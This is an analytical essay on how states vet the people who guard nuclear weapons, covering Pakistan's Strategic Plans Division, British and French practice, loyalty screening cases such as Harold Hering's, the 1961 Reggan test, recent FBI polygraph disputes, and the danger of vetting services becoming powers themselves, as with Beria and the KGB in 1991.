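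The number of watchers matters less than whether they are independent of one another. If a commissar, a party committee, a political department and an inspector each independently missed half of all corrupt officers, one corrupt officer in 16 would get past all four (0.5⁴). If all four owed their careers to the same patron and ignored the same corrupt officers, half would get past them.

Xi's reforms separated the military's oversight offices but left them all inside the military. Wuthnow considers the military's system for policing itself broken, since the purges reached leaders of the Political Work Department, the commission that supervises legal affairs and the military courts. In February 2026 he thought the discipline inspectors were the only part of that system Xi had spared, but Lin and colleagues list two of the inspectors' leaders among those purged. The campaign has given the inspectors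 more power, yet no civilian auditor checks their work.

The party's supervisors also assessed political loyalty, which corrupt officers could easily display by attending study sessions, repeating the leader's phrases and praising the current campaign. Suppose 30% of officers are corrupt, and 98% of them pass a political assessment, compared with 99% of honest officers. Among those who pass, 29.8% will be corrupt, so passing is almost no evidence of honesty. The assessment could even favor corrupt officers, because an officer with something to hide has more reason than an honest one to look enthusiastic.

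He Weidong's case shows how little such displays reveal. In March 2024 he called for a crackdown on "fake combat capabilities" in the military, and political officers echoed him. Nineteen months later the party expelled him for crimes involving very large sums of money.

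## How does Pakistan vet its nuclear workforce, and how do Britain and France differ?

Pakistan checks its nuclear workers' finances and mental health, as the United States does, and their politics, as China does. It also looks into their religion. The Strategic Plans Division (SPD), the military-run secretariat that manages and secures the program, has to worry both about workers who become ill or fall into debt and about calm, capable ones who sympathize with Islamist militants fighting the Pakistani state.

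### Why Pakistan built a program

Before 1998, Pakistan's military barely supervised the country's nuclear scientists. Gaurav Kampani, a researcher at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites Pakistani observers who said that the nuclear laboratories answered to the military in name only and largely ran their own finances and organization. The overriding aim was to get a bomb. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998 and then needed a system to control them. In February 2000 its military ruler, General Pervez Musharraf, formally set up a National Command Authority with the Strategic Plans Division (SPD) as its secretariat.

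Retired nuclear scientists' contacts with al-Qaeda in 2001 suggested that people could be dangerous even after leaving their posts. When it emerged in 2003 that A.Q. Khan, the longtime head of Pakistan's main uranium-enrichment laboratory, had sold the technology abroad, officials removed at least 12 people linked to him, according to Dawn's *‘Some people sacked to keep N-programme safe’* (2015).

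Published dates for the start of the reliability program differ. The Pakistani newspaper puts it in mid-2003 or 2004, after those removals. In a late 2007 Wall Street Journal interview, summarized by Dawn, an unnamed general described a multilayered system that officials had put in place over the previous two years. The SPD probably began with basic screening and added to it later.

### What the SPD checks

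The SPD runs two programs with names that are easy to confuse with the American ones. *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal*, by the physicists Hoodbhoy and Mian (2016), describes a Personnel Reliability Program for scientists and other civilians in the weapons complex, and a Human Reliability Program for members of the armed forces assigned to it. Hoodbhoy and Mian estimate that the SPD has at least 12,000 staff.

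Candidates go through Pakistan's program before they start work. After that, officials periodically review every employee's family background, education, political affiliation and religious inclinations, according to Dawn. They also look at personal finances and psychological health. The repeated family checks are presumably meant to find new ties, such as a brother who has joined a militant group.

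The SPD's security division has its own counterintelligence teams, and intelligence agencies keep monitoring scientists after they retire. The American program ends monitoring when people leave nuclear duty, so it would not have detected retired scientists meeting al-Qaeda. In June 2022 Pakistan's prime minister told Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the military's main spy agency, to screen all government officers before hiring, promotion or an important posting, according to The Express Tribune's *PM tasks ISI to vet govt officers*. It is unclear whether this changed anything for nuclear staff.

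The government describes the program differently to foreigners. *Pakistan's Overview of Nuclear Security Regime* (2024), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs booklet whose earlier editions came out alongside international conferences, gives the aim as finding "at-risk employees before they become a threat." It says people in sensitive posts must be balanced in personality, behavior, health and professional traits. An American commander would recognize this standard, but the booklet's description of the program leaves out religion and politics, which SPD officials have discussed openly with journalists.

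Pakistan also has protections besides vetting. Hoodbhoy and Mian cite a history by Feroz Hassan Khan, a former SPD officer, which suggests that two people must be present to move a weapon and three to arm one. It also describes authorization codes and the storage of warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft. At civil nuclear sites, a 2019 regulation requires operators to monitor whether staff remain trustworthy and to keep anyone in the most sensitive areas under continuous surveillance, by the two-person rule or an equivalent. That regulation is published and a regulator can inspect the operators, but nothing comparable seems to be public for the people who handle warheads.

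### Telling piety from extremism

Most Pakistanis are Muslim, and many are devout, so the SPD cannot treat religious commitment as a warning sign. The general interviewed in 2007 said officials did not mind religious employees but "don't want people with extreme thoughts." Feroz Hassan Khan said the system could tell a "fundo," or fundamentalist, from someone who was "simply pious."

SPD officials told the Wall Street Journal about an electronics engineer who had handed out pamphlets for an ultraconservative Islamic party and pressed colleagues to join him at its rallies at a local mosque. He had broken no law. Officials warned him, moved him out of a sensitive area, and later dismissed him. Security agents continued to watch him, and the general knew he was tutoring students in a small room off the side of his house.

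The case shows that the SPD could respond in stages and act without proof of a crime, as a reliability program must. But the engineer was easy to find because he recruited openly at work. Someone planning to help militants steal nuclear material would have good reason to avoid pamphlets, rallies and arguments about religion.

Officials could try to find such people by asking about their beliefs. Hoodbhoy and Mian report that institutions in the weapons complex have asked job applicants for the following information:

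| Information requested | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Sect within Sunni Islam | Little about support for violence |
| Spiritual leader, if any | A tie to a preacher who supports violence |
| Mosque attended on Fridays, and its prayer leader | The same, and agents can check the answer |
| Number of prayers a day | How devout the applicant is, or claims to be |
| Membership of a religious party | Open political commitments |

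The question about prayer is nearly useless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 workers would help militants, and all 10 pray five times a day, but so do half of their colleagues. Rejecting everyone who prays that often would remove the 10, along with about 5,000 harmless people. Some of the 10 would probably lie, too. The questions about mosques and preachers are more useful because they concern ties to particular people, whom investigators can look into.

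The question about sect may do some harm. Shia applicants have to list themselves under "any other," and Hoodbhoy and Mian think the institutions discourage Shias from applying. The Pakistani Taliban are Sunni militants who have often attacked Shias, so turning Shias away would do little to keep out Taliban sympathizers.

What counts as extremism has also changed with government policy. General Zia-ul-Haq, who ruled from 1977 to 1988, had recruiting stations hang banners calling for faith, piety and holy war. The army worked closely with Islamist fighters against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan in the 1980s and backed militants against India in Kashmir in the 1990s. After September 2001 Musharraf publicly abandoned the Taliban, and soldiers later had to fight them and their Pakistani allies. An officer who had worked with militants on orders in 1995 could therefore look suspect ten years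 later, much as Soviet training came to count against the engineers at China's Factory 221. Kampani thought the army still distinguished between good and bad terrorists after its break with the Taliban. If so, a screener also had to know which militants the state approved of at the time.

Many soldiers had doubts about the new policy. Hoodbhoy and Mian write that junior soldiers openly asked why they had to attack men who claimed to be fighting for Islam, and that some units reportedly refused to confront the Taliban in 2010. Most people with such doubts would never help anyone steal a weapon. But the SPD dismisses people for extreme thoughts and keeps watching them afterward, so a nuclear guard who knows this would be unwise to mention any doubts.

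### How many people the program removes

In March 2015 Tahir Raza Naqvi, a retired brigadier working for the SPD, told a seminar in Islamabad that the program had led to the dismissal of "some people." He would not say how many or why they had failed. He told Dawn that they had "negative tendencies" that could have affected national security, called them "incorrigible," and added that the checks were "very solid."

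"Some people" could mean five or five hundred. If the SPD removed 3% of 12,000 people a year, about the American program's rate in 1990, that would be 360 people. The two rates would not be strictly comparable, because Americans who lose certification usually keep a job, while Naqvi was talking about people who lost theirs. Even an exact figure would not show how many unsuitable people remained, but a breakdown by cause would show whether the SPD mostly finds illness, debt or militant sympathies. The Pentagon let Abrams publish such a breakdown without revealing where it kept its weapons, so secrecy about the arsenal is a weak reason to withhold one.

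### Who checks the screeners

Hoodbhoy and Mian object that the people who judge loyalty come from the same divided army and society as the people they judge. Outsiders do not know how the SPD chooses the officers who make clearance decisions, or how committed those officers are to opposing militancy. Khalid Kidwai, who led the SPD until the end of 2013, has said that it "is not an island" and is very much part of the larger military. That military has had repeated trouble with insiders:

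| Year | Case |
|---|---|
| 1995 | Authorities arrested Major General Zahirul Islam Abbasi and 38 other officers over an attempted coup |
| 2003 | Army and air force officers were behind two attempts to kill Musharraf |
| 2009 | A former member of the army's medical corps led an attack on army headquarters |
| 2011 | Militants fought for 18 hours inside a naval base in Karachi, and naval officials told a parliamentary committee that insiders were involved |
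| 2012 | A court-martial convicted Brigadier Ali Khan and four other officers of ties to Hizb ut-Tahrir, a group that wants a global Islamic state |

Guards outside the armed forces have also turned on the people they were protecting. In January 2011 Mumtaz Qadri, a police commando assigned to guard Salman Taseer, the governor of Punjab province, shot him dead because Taseer had criticized the country's blasphemy laws.

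These cases show how hard the SPD's task is, but not that its program failed, since none of these men is known to have worked for it. Brigadier Khan reportedly came from a family with three generations of military service and had a strong professional record, so a check of his family and career would have counted in his favor. In Karachi, the attackers entered through a blind spot in the base's camera coverage. An insider can reveal such a gap without being present at the attack, so vetting has to cover people who know how a site is protected as well as those who handle its weapons.

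Screeners may also fail to notice beliefs they share. In 1989 seven senior officers visited Hoodbhoy or Mian at a university in Islamabad to discuss nuclear strategy. One of them said Pakistan should use its weapons only if its army faced defeat, because "we cannot allow ourselves to be dishonored." The others agreed. All seven might have passed any test of loyalty or mental health, and a screener with the same background might have found nothing odd in the answer.

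Kampani, writing soon after the attempts on Musharraf's life, gives the best reply to these worries. A president appears in public and uses known routes, while the locations of warheads are secret. Pakistan was believed to keep the nuclear cores apart from the assemblies that set them off in peacetime, so a thief would have had to get into more than one secret site. Musharraf's enemies in the army wanted to change the country's policies, and giving a bomb to terrorists would not have done that. Hoodbhoy and Mian themselves acknowledge no known attack aimed at seizing a Pakistani weapon and no credible evidence that militants have obtained weapons material.

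Kampani's argument weakens as the arsenal changes. Pakistan had about 130 warheads at the end of 2014 and has about 170 now, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026). Its newer cruise missiles and short-range battlefield weapons may need their warheads fitted in advance, and relatively junior commanders may need more control over them in a crisis. Pakistan would then depend less on separate storage and more on its judgment of individual officers.

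### What outsiders have been able to see

In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, said publicly that Pakistan's controls appeared tight enough to prevent extremist sympathizers from seizing a weapon. But in secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US director of national intelligence called knowledge about the security of Pakistan's weapons one of the most critical intelligence gaps, according to Hoodbhoy and Mian. American officials may have believed what Pakistan told them, but they evidently could not check much of it.

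Civil nuclear security is easier to assess. Tahir Mahmood Azad notes in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security in South Asia* (2021) that Pakistan's score rose by seven points in the 2020 ranking of protection against theft of nuclear materials by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, which named it the most improved country. The increase came a year after the new regulation for civil sites, so it may partly reflect better rules on paper. The same index listed political instability, ineffective governance, corruption and armed groups as serious problems, and careful screening cannot remove them.

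A team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) completed the newest review, the agency's first physical protection mission to Pakistan, on October 9, 2026. The experts reviewed the country's laws and regulations and visited a closed power reactor in Karachi, according to Radio Pakistan's *IAEA completes IPPAS mission in Pakistan* (2026). They judged the protection of nuclear materials and sites "robust" but called for improvements, ABC Color reported. The mission is good evidence that Pakistan takes civil nuclear security seriously and will let foreigners look at some of it, but a visit to a closed reactor provides little evidence about the people who guard warheads.

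The official account of the vetting procedure is believable, since critics and former officials agree on most of what the SPD checks. No public evidence supports Naqvi's claim that the checks are "very solid". The critics have shown that the SPD recruits from a military with a serious insider problem, but not that SPD staff are as risky as the rest of the military.

### Britain and France

In 1991, according to Abrams, Britain gave its nuclear personnel only the ordinary checks of fitness for military service. Its nuclear weapons also had no coded locks, so it relied heavily on the character of its crews, but it did less than the United States or France to examine that character. The British army had begun urine tests in 1986, but only for soldiers suspected of using drugs. Officials estimated at the time that a third of the 30,000 people who joined the armed forces each year had already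 used drugs.

France did much more vetting. All recruits took written tests and saw a psychologist or psychiatrist. Those chosen for nuclear work then went through a security investigation, a physical examination and a written psychological test, and doctors re-examined them twice a year. Officers who could launch land-based missiles were volunteers with good records and at least four years' experience. France chose submarine crews partly for their ability to cope with stress.

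With examinations every six months, a problem that began at a random time would start an average of three months before the next one. Nobody could avoid being examined by staying away from doctors, as someone in the American military program could. The examinations would have been better at finding illness than at finding a healthy officer with militant sympathies, the danger that most worries Pakistan.

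Neither Britain nor France appears to publish a current rulebook like the American manual, so it is unclear whether France still examines its nuclear personnel twice a year or whether Britain has added a special program. Both have fewer kinds of nuclear post to fill than in 1991, because France gave up its land-based missiles in 1996 and Britain retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998. Submarines now carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons, and their crews face drug tests. In 2017 the Royal Navy discharged nine sailors from the missile submarine *Vigilant* after they tested positive for cocaine.

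## Does screening for loyalty produce reliable custodians?

The nine *Vigilant* sailors may have been perfectly loyal. Reliability screening and loyalty screening are meant to catch different faults. An officer who adores the government but drinks before a shift would fail a reliability screening, but a ruler who wants loyal crews may keep that officer and reject a sober, careful colleague who thinks the ruler is making a mistake.

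A state cannot ignore loyalty, because a steady person like John Walker can sell secrets for years. But people can be loyal to different things, and the object of their loyalty matters most when a leader breaks the law or loses power:

| Allegiance to | If the leader gives an illegal order | If the leader lawfully loses office |
|---|---|---|
| A constitution | Refuses | Serves the successor |
| An institution, such as the army | Does what its commanders do | Serves the successor if its commanders do |
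| A person | Obeys | May go on obeying the old leader |

In ordinary times the three kinds of officer behave alike, so a screener can watch them for years without learning how to tell them apart. The Department of Defense manual requires allegiance to the United States and does not mention the president. Soviet officials checked political records, but they would have learned little from party membership about which side an officer would favor if the party's leaders turned against each other.

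### Why an insecure ruler might want a weaker deputy

In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin use a formal model to explain why dictators surround themselves with mediocre people. (A vizier was a chief minister in various Muslim states.) In their model, a challenger tries to win over the ruler's deputy. An able deputy can tell whether the challenger is strong enough to win, and so knows when betraying the ruler is worthwhile. A mediocre deputy stays loyal because backing a challenger who might lose is too risky without that knowledge.

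The following example uses invented numbers and these assumptions:

- 30% of challengers are strong. A challenger wins only if he is strong and the deputy joins him.
- A deputy who stays loyal gets 10. One who joins a strong challenger gets 20, and one who joins a weak challenger loses 30.
- The able deputy always recognizes a strong challenger. The mediocre deputy knows only the 30% average.
- The able deputy's work is worth 8 more to the ruler than the mediocre deputy's. Being overthrown costs the ruler 50.

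Betrayal would give the mediocre deputy an average payoff of −15 (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 30), so he stays loyal for a payoff of 10. The able deputy betrays the ruler whenever the challenger is strong. Those betrayals lose the ruler 15 on average (0.3 × 50), which is more than the 8 gained from the able deputy's better work, so the ruler picks the mediocre one. The ruler would pick the able deputy if fewer than 16% of challengers were strong. At 5%, for example, the expected loss would be only 2.5.

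The ruler could try to buy the able deputy's loyalty, but would have to raise his pay from 10 to at least 20 to get work worth 8 more. A deputy of middling ability is a better option. With these payoffs, a deputy should switch sides only if he is more than 80% sure that the challenger is strong. A deputy who judges challengers correctly 80% of the time would be only 63% sure after judging one to be strong, so he would stay loyal.

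Later models reach similar conclusions in other ways. In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), a capable minister has less to lose from the ruler's fall if the next ruler would also want to hire him. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* describes a work-in-progress model in which the deputy himself may seize power. Rulers in that model usually want deputies who are neither very weak nor very strong, as Stalin did with Vyacheslav Molotov, but a highly competent ruler can risk having a highly competent deputy. A very incompetent ruler may have no deputy at all.

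*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the original paper's two authors, calls the paper's model a "toy model", useful for showing roughly how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. Its main weakness as a guide to nuclear custody is that it assumes people who are good at their jobs are also good at judging a power struggle. A technician who is excellent at inspecting warheads is probably no better than anyone else at guessing who will win a coup. The argument applies much better to the head of a warhead directorate or a missile force, who follows politics and could help decide the outcome.

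### Armies built to prevent coups

Rulers who fear their own officers often promote by political reliability, restrict training, rotate commanders and set up rival forces. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. In a 2011 study of wars between states from 1967 to 1999, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found that armies more heavily coup-proofed than their opponents tended to suffer more casualties relative to those they inflicted.

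Rulers who fear coups often run poor or divided countries whose armies would fight badly anyway, so loyalty screening may not explain their poor performance. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) partly addresses this problem by following the same regimes over time. Early in Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein kept tight political control over promotions, training and command. After serious defeats in 1986 he loosened it, chiefly for the Republican Guard, which then fought much better. Iraq was also well armed by then, used chemical weapons heavily and faced an exhausted enemy, so the looser control doesn't fully explain the improvement. North Vietnam is harder for critics of loyalty screening to explain, because its army had party commissars throughout and still fought very well. Political supervision seems to do less damage where the leadership is secure enough to promote officers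 for competence as well as loyalty.

Battlefield results are indirect evidence about people who guard warheads. Splitting an army into rival forces makes attacks harder to coordinate, but a similar split between Soviet warhead units and missile units made an unauthorized launch harder. Promoting loyal officers over more capable ones has no such advantage for custody. It did not keep thieves out of China's missile force, even though officers there spent their careers under political supervision.

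### The major who asked about the president

The American program screens for loyalty and reliability together by requiring both a positive attitude to nuclear duty and steadiness. Major Harold Hering's case shows how hard it can be to tell which requirement an officer has failed.

Hering had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected a promotion to lieutenant colonel. In 1973, while training as a missile launch officer, he asked his teacher after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, President Richard Nixon was then deeply depressed about the Watergate scandal. Hering assumed that some check stopped one man from ordering a launch on a whim, and he wanted to know what it was.

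The Air Force took Hering out of the class. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, recounts what followed. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders. The Air Force replied that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether an order was lawful. Hering said he did need to know, "because I am a human being." He lost his appeals, left the Air Force in 1975 and became a long-haul truck driver.

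General Russell Dougherty, who headed the command that ran the missiles, said Hering had always attached conditions to turning his key. But Hering insisted that he had always been willing to follow orders, though his conscience would be troubled if nobody explained the safeguards.

The case for removing him rests on deterrence, which weakens if an enemy thinks American crews might stop to debate an order. A launch officer also has very little information with which to judge an order. The codes can confirm that a message comes from the proper authority, but to a crew underground, an order to retaliate could look the same as an order to start a war. If every crew had to be satisfied about the reasons, a few junior officers could overrule an elected president.

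The objection is that removing people for such questions selects against those who would refuse an unlawful order. Suppose 20 of 100 trainees would refuse an order they believed was plainly illegal, and 10 of them say so in training. If the Air Force removes those 10, the share who would refuse falls from 20% to 11%. In the 1980s, a squadron's launch required four officers to agree. The chance that all four would obey the illegal order rises from 41% (0.8⁴) to 62% after the removals. The 10 who would refuse but didn't say so remain, and commanders now know less about them.

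Individual refusals might not have stopped a launch, because other crews could have taken part. The squadron's safety also depended on how often such officers would wrongly refuse a lawful order, which nobody can measure in peacetime. These are good reasons to put the main legal check higher in the chain of command. PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reports that Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces, told senators that the military must follow legal orders, not illegal ones. He also said the legal principles of necessity, distinction and proportionality apply to nuclear weapons. Senior officers have access to lawyers and intelligence that a launch crew lacks. But a check at their level depends on how presidents choose them, and choosing them for personal loyalty weakens it.

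### Removal without punishment

In Captain Larry Tilley's case, unlike Hering's, the question of whether to take a doubter off missile duty was separate from the question of whether to end his career. Tilley had served four years on a Titan missile crew as an enlisted man and had an excellent record as an officer when the Air Force ordered him back to missile duty in 1980. In early January 1981 he told his trainers that he had a moral objection to using nuclear weapons offensively. At a briefing on January 5 he learned that an unprovoked first strike was against American policy, and afterward he said he could turn the key.

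The Air Force decertified him anyway, saying he would insist on judging each launch for himself. No report of his interviews recorded such a demand. A board then voted to discharge him, and he left in November 1981. The Air Force's records board later recommended unanimously that he get his job back, but an assistant secretary overruled it.

The U.S. Claims Court (1989) ruled for Tilley. It accepted that there is "no room in a missile silo" for wavering over an authentic order, and left it to the Air Force to decide who was fit for missile duty. But the reliability rules required people to disclose their doubts and barred punishing them merely for failing to qualify. Tilley had disclosed his doubts as required, and the Air Force had ended his career for it. The judge pointed out that no officer who wanted to stay in the service would reveal moral doubts if the penalty was discharge.

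The assistant secretary had defended his decision by citing 49 similar separations of missile officers between 1979 and 1985, about seven a year. The U.S. Claims Court said that if the Air Force had applied the same policy to all of them, it had broken its own regulation 49 times. The figure also means that Hering, the only such officer most people have heard of, was far from alone.

The ruling is a sensible compromise because it lets commanders remove doubters from the console quickly and gives doubters a reason to speak. It does not help with the selection problem, since the officers left in the silos are still those who had no doubts or kept quiet about them. Hering told Slate that he would ask his question again, but that he was perhaps "not a good match" for launch duty.

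### Two sets of orders in the Sahara

Hering worried that a single president might give an unlawful order. In April 1961, two rival authorities gave conflicting orders to the custodians of a French nuclear device. Bruno Tertrais reconstructs the episode in the volume he edited with Sokolski.

France was then preparing its fourth nuclear test at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. On the night of April 21, four generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. De Gaulle ordered the test, recently postponed to May 1, to go ahead as soon as possible. Maurice Challe, who led the revolt, told Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test, to hold off. According to one witness, Challe telephoned Thiry, a fellow air force general he knew well, and asked him to "keep it for us."

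Thiry hesitated for about a day. Some accounts say he sided with the rebels at first, and others say he was deliberately vague with Challe. The chain of command didn't make clear whom he should obey. His test unit answered to Paris and had its own communications link, but the base answered to the Sahara command for law and order and depended on Algiers for supplies. On April 23 the general commanding the Sahara joined the revolt and pressed Thiry to wait.

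Nobody could be sure of the troops there either, some of whom more or less openly supported the rebels. The colonel who ran the base kept his armored units out in the desert heat on the pretext of an exercise. To move the device to its tower, about 50 kilometers away, a heavily guarded convoy set off empty, and an engineer drove the core components there in his own small Citroën.

Thiry set off the device at 6:05 a.m. on April 25. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, though nobody at Reggan knew it. Sandstorms had started overnight, and an engineer in charge of the device later said they would normally have postponed the test. The explosion yielded around one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18.

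Tertrais finds that de Gaulle blew up the device mainly to show who was in charge, rather than to keep it from the rebels as some writers claim, though fear of a seizure probably affected Thiry's timing. Tertrais doubts that the device was ever in real danger. The rebels needed their few regiments to hold the coastal cities, and the device was not a usable weapon. Its parts were stored separately, and only machinery in the test tower could assemble them. Still, holding it would have given the rebels a means of blackmail, or at least a lot of publicity.

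Personal loyalty would have been a poor basis for choosing the custodians. Two of the rebel generals, Raoul Salan and Edmond Jouhaud, had led the movement that returned de Gaulle to power in 1958, and de Gaulle had put Challe in command in Algeria later that year. All three might have passed a test of devotion to him then, but they turned on him when his policy changed. The staff at Reggan leaned toward Paris largely because they worked on the nuclear program, which de Gaulle had made a priority and Salan and Jouhaud had opposed. Their attachment to the program, along with distance and the design of the device, probably did more to protect the device than anyone's loyalty to de Gaulle.

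### Loyalty tests and polygraphs since 2025

American security agencies have recently been accused of testing employees' loyalty to individual leaders. None of the main disputes is about certifying people for nuclear duty, but they involve similar tools and staff.

At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, Kash Patel, the future FBI director, said that nobody would lose a job over case assignments and that the bureau would protect all employees from political retribution, according to a transcript from Sen. Blumenthal's office (2025). Nine agents and analysts sued in 2026 after the FBI fired them in February. They had worked on the investigation into classified files that Donald Trump kept at his Florida home. According to Associated Press' *FBI agents and analysts fired for roles in Trump classified files probe* (2026), they say that managers assigned them to the case and that the bureau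 fired them for lacking "political and personal loyalty to Trump." Patel has testified that employees he fired had "weaponized" the FBI. Both sides therefore claim to be defending a nonpartisan bureau, and they disagree about whether the nine let politics affect their work.

In an earlier lawsuit, Brian Driscoll, a senior agent, alleged more specifically that a member of Trump's transition team asked him before the 2025 inauguration when he had started supporting Trump and how he had voted. Driscoll declined to answer. According to Michigan Public (2025), a White House spokeswoman responded to the suit by saying that Patel leads the FBI and manages all aspects of it. That does not address the alleged questions.

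The polygraph disputes are partly about what examiners asked. In April 2025 an FBI spokesperson said the bureau had begun the tests because of serious leaks that could have damaged its security protocols (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025). But sources told the New York Times that examiners had asked a senior employee about making negative remarks about Patel (Marcus, *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*). *FBI Under Patel Uses Polygraphs to Root Out Critics* (Neavling) quotes the former agent James Davidson's response: "An FBI employee's loyalty is to the Constitution." Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he doesn't order any polygraph tests. People familiar with the recent tests told the Times that he had ordered them (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker).

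Asking whether an agent leaked a secret is ordinary security work, but asking whether the agent criticized the boss tests personal loyalty. An agent who would make a good custodian might well fail that test.

FBI Director Patel also granted polygraph waivers to his deputy, Dan Bongino, and two other staff members who had not cleared the test, according to Defense One (2025). The standard questions cover drug use, crime, foreign contacts and the handling of classified information, which are similar to a reliability program's concerns. One official knew of only one waiver in seven years under a previous director. A failed screening polygraph is weak evidence, so a waiver can be reasonable, but it is harder to justify if the director trusts the test when it is used on critics.

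The disputes reached the top of the military in September 2026, when some of its highest-ranking officials took polygraphs in an investigation of leaks about weapons stockpiles, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*. Schneid (2026), in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, wrote that the tests were meant to find a leaker but also showed how far the department would go to stop disclosures. O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, called the tests "more theater than fact" in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. The Pentagon has a better case for using polygraphs than an agency that screens everyone, because its examiners could ask about a specific leak.

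*Trump DOJ's Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* (McHardy, 2026) reports that by November the Justice Department was threatening its own top officials with lie detector tests. If officials chosen partly for loyalty did leak, their loyalty was a poor predictor of whether they would keep information confidential; otherwise, the department was spending effort on people it had little reason to doubt.

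## Can the people who do the vetting become a power of their own?

An official who decides which people are cleared for critical posts can approve friends and reject rivals, often on grounds that the rejected person never sees and cannot contest. The official also keeps the files, which in a program that works well contain debts, affairs and illnesses that people honestly reported. Anyone who wants to complain about the vetting has to consider that the official could use this information against them.

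A vetter can fill posts with clients without the power to appoint anyone. Suppose one candidate in five owes the vetter a favor, and commanders propose candidates without knowing this. If the vetter approves all of these clients and a quarter of the other candidates, half of those approved will be clients. The vetter would have to reject 60% of all candidates, which commanders might notice. Rejecting only half of the others would lower that rate to 40%, which would be less conspicuous, and clients would still make up a third of those approved.

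### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call the general problem the guardianship dilemma. A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Machiavelli warned princes that an able mercenary captain would pursue his own greatness and an incapable one would ruin them. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

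They nevertheless think the usual argument is flawed, because a general who seizes power must also fight the enemies the army was supposed to fight. Suppose a general values life under the current ruler at 0.4 and ruling himself at 1, but gets either only if the army defeats the outside threat. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.1 and succeeds three times in four. If the army has a 75% chance of defeating the threat, loyalty is worth 0.30 to him (0.4 × 0.75) and a coup is worth 0.46 (0.75 × 0.75 − 0.1), so he rebels. If a graver threat cuts that chance to 25%, loyalty is worth 0.10 and a coup about 0.09, so he stays loyal.

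In their model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a mix of privileges and limits that keeps the army loyal, though this sometimes makes the army fight less well. The danger of a coup returns when the generals know more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler overestimates the threat and pays for a strong army, its commanders know they would have little to fear after taking over. The paper's online *Appendix C* adds that armies have reasons to misreport threats, and that rulers often create rival intelligence services to check the reports.

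This exception probably fits a vetting service better than an army. Outsiders can count an enemy's tanks, but most estimates of how many traitors work in a nuclear program come from the service that hunts for them. That service can expect more money and wider powers if the number is high.

A guard can also betray a ruler without staging a coup. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can decline to put down an uprising. A vetting service could similarly clear a plotter or ignore a warning, and later call it a mistake.

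### Beria's two jobs

Lavrenti Beria took charge of the Soviet secret police in 1938 and of the bomb project in 1945. He gave up the interior ministry early in 1946, but decisions about who could work on the bomb could still reach him. In the early 1950s, a vetting commission at the Sarov weapons center wanted to remove the physicist Lev Altshuler, who had told its members he disagreed with the party's line on genetics. Yuli Khariton, the center's chief scientist, later recalled telephoning Beria, who asked only whether the project really needed Altshuler. Khariton said it did, and Altshuler stayed.

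The project benefited from having a chief who could overrule the vetters, but Altshuler kept his job as a favor that Beria could have withdrawn. Complaining about Beria was risky. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa did so in letters to Stalin in 1945, then left the project and lost the institute he directed. He reportedly escaped arrest because Stalin, the one man who outranked Beria, refused to allow it.

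After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took over a merged security and interior ministry while still running the bomb project. That July, a senior manager of the project told a party meeting that Beria had crossed out the space for the premier's signature on the decision to test a hydrogen bomb and signed it himself. Beria was already under arrest and officials were competing to denounce him, so the story may have been exaggerated. Even so, few of his colleagues could independently check what he was doing with the weapons.

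Those colleagues could not use the police to arrest Beria, because he ran the police. His ministry also supplied the Kremlin's guards, so on June 26 the plotters smuggled armed army officers past them by car. The officers seized Beria at a meeting, and the state executed him in December. Stalin had executed Beria's two predecessors as secret police chief, but this had not reduced the power of the post.

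### Three days in August 1991

The KGB still vetted military officers, supplied President Mikhail Gorbachev's bodyguards and operated his telephones when its chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, helped lead the coup against Gorbachev.

Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros, in Crimea, with nine General Staff officers who operated the "nuclear briefcase," a portable terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. Three were on duty at a time, in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his. The officers took orders only from the president, but KGB guards controlled who entered and left the grounds. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the officers' testimony to prosecutors.

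At 4:32 p.m. on August 18 their lines went dead. The senior officer on duty asked the head of the KGB's guards directorate what was happening, and the general told him it was none of his business. The next morning the relief shift arrived from a military resort where they had no radio, television or telephone in their rooms. A border guard colonel turned them away but gave them a transistor radio, and from it they learned that Gorbachev was supposedly too ill to govern. Their commander in Moscow could not reach them until a deputy chairman of the KGB allowed the call. That evening the officers flew to Moscow with the terminal, whose memory had been erased. Gorbachev regained control on August 21, about 73 hours after losing it, according to Sokov's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais.

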